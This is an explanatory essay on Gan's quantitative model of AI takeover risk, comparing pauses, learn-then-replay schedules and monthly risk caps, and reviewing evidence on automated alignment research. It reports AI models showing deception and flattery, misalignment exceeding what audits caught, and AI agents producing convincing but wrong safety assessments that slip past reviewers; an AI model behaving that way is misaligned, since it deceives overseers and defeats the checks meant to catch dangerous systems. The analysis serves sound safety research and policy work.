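Without any safety knowledge, merely having the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. In general, the minimum time in months is

T = ln(h/c)/(0.236 × a),

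where h is the final model's unprotected hazard, c is the cap, 0.236 is the fastest possible monthly learning at the fitted productivity, and a is the true productivity as a multiple of the fitted one.

At the fitted productivity, the work takes 17.2 of the 30 months available. At 0.57 of that productivity, it takes all 30, and below that no rule can keep both limits. At half the fitted productivity, for example, the regulator would have to allow more than 16 months of delay instead of 12, or raise the cap to at least 0.08 a month.

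Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it is calculated as if all computing power went into safety research for the whole 30 months, leaving none for building the final model. It also leaves out the step risk of each advance.

People who think AI is less dangerous do not automatically escape this problem, because the required productivity depends on the size of the cap relative to the full-speed risk. Gan reruns the example with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, tightening the cap in proportion, and gets the same required productivity of 0.57 each time. If the regulator instead kept the original cap and the full-speed risk was 10%, the formula would require a productivity of only about 0.21.

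### Research first, then the original schedule

Gan's main policy is learn-then-replay. For 12 months the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and builds no stronger model. The laboratory's computing power quadruples in that time. It then follows its original development path, reaching every capability exactly 12 months late and using the same amount of computing power at each stage as originally planned. That amount is now 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, so the other 87.5% can stay in safety research.

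This policy keeps both limits if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Productivity must be higher than 0.57 times that value mainly because the laboratory goes through the last stages at full pace. Step risk then doubles the hazard, which requires one more halving. If productivity could be anywhere between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, nobody yet knows whether another policy would keep both limits.

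At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, while full speed would carry a risk of about 88% by the model's formulas. At the higher, fitted productivity, the risks are 2% and 75% respectively. Gan compares the 8% with the 75%, although the two figures assume different productivities.

The cap alone would allow a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed, if the hazard stayed at the limit of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months. Learn-then-replay does far better because its hazard stays well below the cap until the end. A regulator who cares about the total risk could limit that directly, though Gan notes that such a limit would face the same problem with the deadline.

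The policy also depends on early safety research still being useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07, so it fails even at the fitted value. The 8% includes only the danger until the final model arrives. Gan assumes that an AI still under control at that point can help make its successors safe.

### What customers give up

Under this version of learn-then-replay, customers get no AI services for 30 months. They lose all of the value of those services over the first two years, but only 13% over five years. The five-year loss is small because computing power keeps doubling, so most of the value comes near the end. If the period takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers wait four years and lose 43% of the five-year value.

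If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a less strict version is enough. The laboratory does only safety research for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its computing power to development, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This reduces services by 4.1% over five years, but still by about half over two years. At the fitted productivity, it leaves an 8% risk, compared with 2% for the stricter version.

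The stricter version is worth the extra delay if takeover means extinction. Lowering the risk by six percentage points would prevent 480 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. The extra 4.5 months of delay would lead to at most about 23 million deaths, even if advanced AI would have prevented every death in that time.

Gan counts lost services but leaves out medicine and wider economic growth, which understates the losses from delay. In Jones's case of 10% growth, even the 7.5-month delay in the cheaper version would lower income by about 5% for as long as the fast growth lasted. Gan also doesn't weight services by the chance that anyone survives to use them, which makes full speed look better than it should.

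### When a later pause is better

A month's pause is worthwhile when it removes more later hazard than is added by living with the current model for another month. At the start of Gan's scenario, the hazard still to come totals 1.386. A month of ordinary safety research removes about 0.119 of that, or 8.6% (8.3% once compounding is included), while waiting adds only 0.002. By month 16, waiting adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little later hazard is left for research to reduce.

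Delaying a pause can still be worthwhile for two reasons. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, which is why Bostrom and Amodei favour pausing late. Knowledge gained later also has less time to go out of date. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its development computing power into safety research. If neither applies, pausing immediately is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. It remains best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If instead half of the knowledge goes out of date, starting in month two is best, but the gain is negligible. If both apply, starting in month nine is best and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

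This challenges Bostrom and Amodei less than it seems to, because Gan's model starts only when AI has fully automated coding. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates for that between 2027 and 2030, so an "immediate" pause in the model could be several years away.

A cap on monthly risk can also determine when a pause must start. Suppose both reasons for waiting apply and the cap is 0.15 a month, three times the original cap. A 12-month pause then has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and a later one starts after the hazard has passed the cap. Under the original cap, no 12-month pause of this kind works.

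### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

A rule that fixes how companies divide their computing power also fixes when each capability arrives, but the risk still depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Under a cap on risk, the delay depends on that productivity instead. Gan's cap causes 12 months of delay if productivity matches the fitted value, 25 months if it is half that value, and 52 months if it is a quarter.

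The table shows how much each rule changes the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. Gan adjusts every rule to use a year of delay, except the one that only takes computing power from customers. Gan also rescales the danger so that going at full speed always carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Research does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares for customers and safety research | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
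| Pause, with development computing power moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Cap on monthly risk | −10.5 | +24.5 | Cannot be kept |
| Only older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |

The AI Futures Project considers a risk cap the best of its options if governments can run it well, and it criticises fixed shares for gaining most of their time too early. In Gan's model, time gained early is valuable because safety knowledge lasts, so fixed shares do much better. But Gan's simulated company takes no extra precautions until it reaches the cap, then slows down and moves computing power into safety. A company that planned ahead could use learn-then-replay, which stays within the same cap with the same delay and leaves a 2% risk.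 The table is therefore a good argument against starting safety work late, but not against risk caps.

If safety research is weak, slowing down can increase the risk, because people spend more months living with dangerous models. But an early pause helps a little even if research achieves nothing, because computing power grows during the pause and the laboratory then gets through the dangerous stages faster. This benefit depends on Gan's assumption that the danger of each advance does not depend on its speed. If sudden jumps are more dangerous, as people who worry about overhang believe, even an early pause could add risk.

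The ranking also changes if a rival keeps racing. In that case, Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that the risk to the world rises both when the leader may use only older models for research and when the leader's monthly risk is capped.

### Evidence on safety productivity

The nearest thing to a measurement of safety productivity is evidence about how quickly researchers, including AI systems, can fix known faults in models.

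In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways to let a weak model train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Scores ran from 0%, if the strong model did no better than its teacher, to 100%, if it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 23% in a week. The AI agents reached 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics, but it scored only 47% on coding and brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Anthropic suggests that this early trial may have been too limited, since it tested only one idea.

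An August experiment went better. Anthropic had Claude work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery, one at a time. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between each model's benchmark scores and a perfect score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full study, reports that Claude took six hours on average to beat the best idea from 28 experienced human researchers, and that its methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison was unfair to the humans, who had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their ideas. In a separate test, a weaker Claude model spent 60 hours on an early version of a stronger one and closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% that Anthropic's own training achieved in the released model.

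On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average. If the chance of catastrophe fell by the same proportion, it would halve 2.7 times, which would take Gan's laboratory eight months. But there is no reason to expect the chance of catastrophe to fall in step with the benchmark gap. The benchmarks cover only faults that researchers already know how to test for, and a catastrophe may come from some other fault. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, as learn-then-replay requires them to, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its models do useful safety research.

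Faster research may not bring equally fast progress. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots.

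Shared blind spots can matter more than everything else in Gan's calculation. Suppose three safety tests each miss 10% of dangerous systems. If their errors are independent, one dangerous system in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same systems, one in ten does. An assessor who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the danger a hundredfold, more than the 57-fold reduction the laboratory has to achieve.

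### Can anyone measure a monthly risk?

A cap on risk also requires someone to estimate the hazard before a catastrophe happens. The AI Futures Project would give several independent assessors the same access as employees and average their estimates. It notes that METR's report on frontier risk contains no numerical estimates of this kind. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The term could mean that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or that a billion people are dead. These two outcomes may have very different probabilities.

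When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it found misalignment more severe than its pre-release audits had revealed. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common across its successive production models, which it tentatively attributes to better training. So a company can measurably reduce one fault and still not know how dangerous its model is.

Experience does little to correct the estimates. The chance of a year without catastrophe is 89% if the true hazard is 1% a month and 79% if it is 2%, so such a year hardly helps to tell the two apart. But if an assessor mistook 2% for 1%, the laboratory would still have to halve the hazard once more to meet the cap. At the fitted productivity, that would take almost three months with all computing power in safety research, a quarter of the delay that the regulator allows.
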